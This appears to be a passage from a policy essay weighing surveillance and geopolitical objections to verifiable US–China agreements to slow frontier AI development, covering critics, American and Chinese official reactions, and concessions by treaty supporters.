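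### Few critics have examined the mechanisms

Neither Belrose nor Barnett appears to have published a response to the detailed verification proposals that followed their 2023 essays. The closest thing to one is Belrose's exchange with Manheim that September, which predates most of the engineering work and so does not show what Belrose thinks of it now.

No major civil-liberties group appears to have published an assessment of these treaty mechanisms either. There could be many reasons, including that nobody has asked them for one. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, October 2026) is an introduction for the general public, written because almost nobody outside the field reads the academic papers. It cites a poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The result suggests wide sympathy for a slowdown, but it does not show how much monitoring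 people would accept to get one.

Daley studied the mechanisms closely and was partly persuaded, though his remaining doubts are about secrecy between governments rather than tyranny. Dean Ball is the clearest example of a critic who changed position. He had warned of a governmental cartel but later signed the July 2026 statement. He attributed the change to the need to plan ahead and did not credit any particular mechanism.

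Nvidia and its trade association discussed chip tracking in detail and remained opposed, mostly on grounds of cost, feasibility and effect on customers. The readers who criticized Cankaya's draft thought false alarms and the burden of exact replay might make the system fail. These are serious engineering objections, but they leave open whether a working system would lead to tyranny.

### The surveillance charge repeated

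The clearest restatement of the surveillance objection in 2026 came from Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project (IGP), which studies how governments and companies control digital technology. On June 7, three days after Favaro and Clark's article, IGP replied that exploring verification methods "might be helpful" but did not discuss any. It reprinted a passage from an article it had published almost a year and a half earlier, including the charge of worldwide surveillance.

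IGP also argues that governments would not want to expose their software and hardware to foreign inspectors. Confidential checks are meant to solve that problem, so assessing them would have strengthened IGP's case or shown where it needed to change. It is harder to answer IGP's argument that the other members could not force a sufficiently powerful country to stop a violation, even if inspectors could reliably detect it. Better verification would not change that, although it might make governments less tempted to cheat.

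IGP also drew on its experience promoting a neutral international organization that would identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that working out what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to the institution. This is relevant because a neutral verification body would need the same kind of commitment, and its members would have to share much more sensitive information.

IGP also worried that fear of AI would expand the power of national-security agencies. Two days before the Anthropic article, a presidential order had told federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models the government should examine. Under the order, developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. IGP accepted that the program was voluntary but thought that any review of communication technology by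 security agencies "is not something to be taken lightly". This is its strongest argument for the surveillance objection, since secret criteria are easier to widen than public ones. But the order concerns domestic review of finished models, and a treaty could require its own rules to be public.

### American reactions to the slowdown calls

When Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, most of his American opponents talked about China or about government control of industry. President Trump dismissed the idea within days, saying the United States was ahead and "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its lead over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories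 held accountable but also stressed staying ahead, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which also reported Johnson's remarks.

In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, said that a party will slow down only if it believes its rival will too, and that limits adopted by single companies or countries would struggle to hold. Trusted verification could help create that belief, but it would not persuade a government that wanted to win the race even if its rival was willing to stop.

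David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, preferred to use product liability to hold the industry accountable. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with an approval regime, under which an official body would have to approve AI systems. Liability would need much less machinery, because a court acts after someone is harmed and demands only records relevant to the case. It is a real alternative for faulty products, but it offers little protection against a secret government project or a disaster so large that no company could pay for it.

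Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News. By contrast, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* of "agitating for an AI Cold War". Chinese commentators had made the same accusation a few days earlier.

### Chinese reactions to the slowdown calls

Amodei wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he also warned of "grave danger" if China took the lead, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centers abroad.

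The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the commerce ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". Stan also reported the views of three researchers the newspaper had consulted. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei was asking for cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

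On September 16, Qi quoted three more Chinese experts. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted its rivals to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a cover for companies protecting their investments. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed zero-sum thinking and called for coordination among the major economies. None of the three mentioned verification, although Ma's prediction describes the problem that mutual checks are supposed to solve.

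These commentators feared that the United States would use safety rules to preserve its lead, which is closer to the danger of leverage than to the surveillance objection. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the American plan for location checks is one-sided. A treaty with equal inspection rights would answer part of it, but continued export controls would give China reason to doubt that the two sides were equal.

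Chinese officials did not reject international rules on AI altogether. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reported that on September 14, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering" and "vicious competition" but called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development together. Castillo and Chan noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. He runs an intelligence agency, so Chinese citizens would have good reason to ask what such a system would monitor.

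In a personal blog post on September 13, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu argued that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that," Liu wrote. He feared that a few companies would keep the best systems for themselves. A cap on the largest training runs could still allow developers to publish smaller models. But checks on how people use a model would conflict with his aim, because anyone can run a published model on a machine that no verifier monitors.

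### What supporters concede

The MIRI researchers who drafted the treaty against superintelligence want verification to work, but they accept that the treaty would open some routes to authoritarian rule. They think the world's present course is more dangerous. They are right to compare the two, since a tyrant could also use unrestricted AI, but their conclusion is as hard to check as Belrose's estimate of 30 to 40%.

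Amodei conceded to the critics of 2023 that a pause "made little sense back then", but his reason differed from theirs. He thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, so extra time would have helped little. He also acknowledged that it would be difficult to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying.

Baker and colleagues' largest concession is that they think no agreement could indefinitely prevent people from reaching a given level of AI ability, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They would use verification to watch the most advanced systems, so governments could understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production and perhaps large experiments with algorithms, which Baker and colleagues call a costly option.

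On this point they are closer to Barnett than to supporters of an indefinite ban. A temporary agreement limited to large data centers would avoid much of what he feared, if governments let it end. His example of Germany's nuclear moratorium is a reason to write an expiry date into the treaty and require a new vote to extend it.
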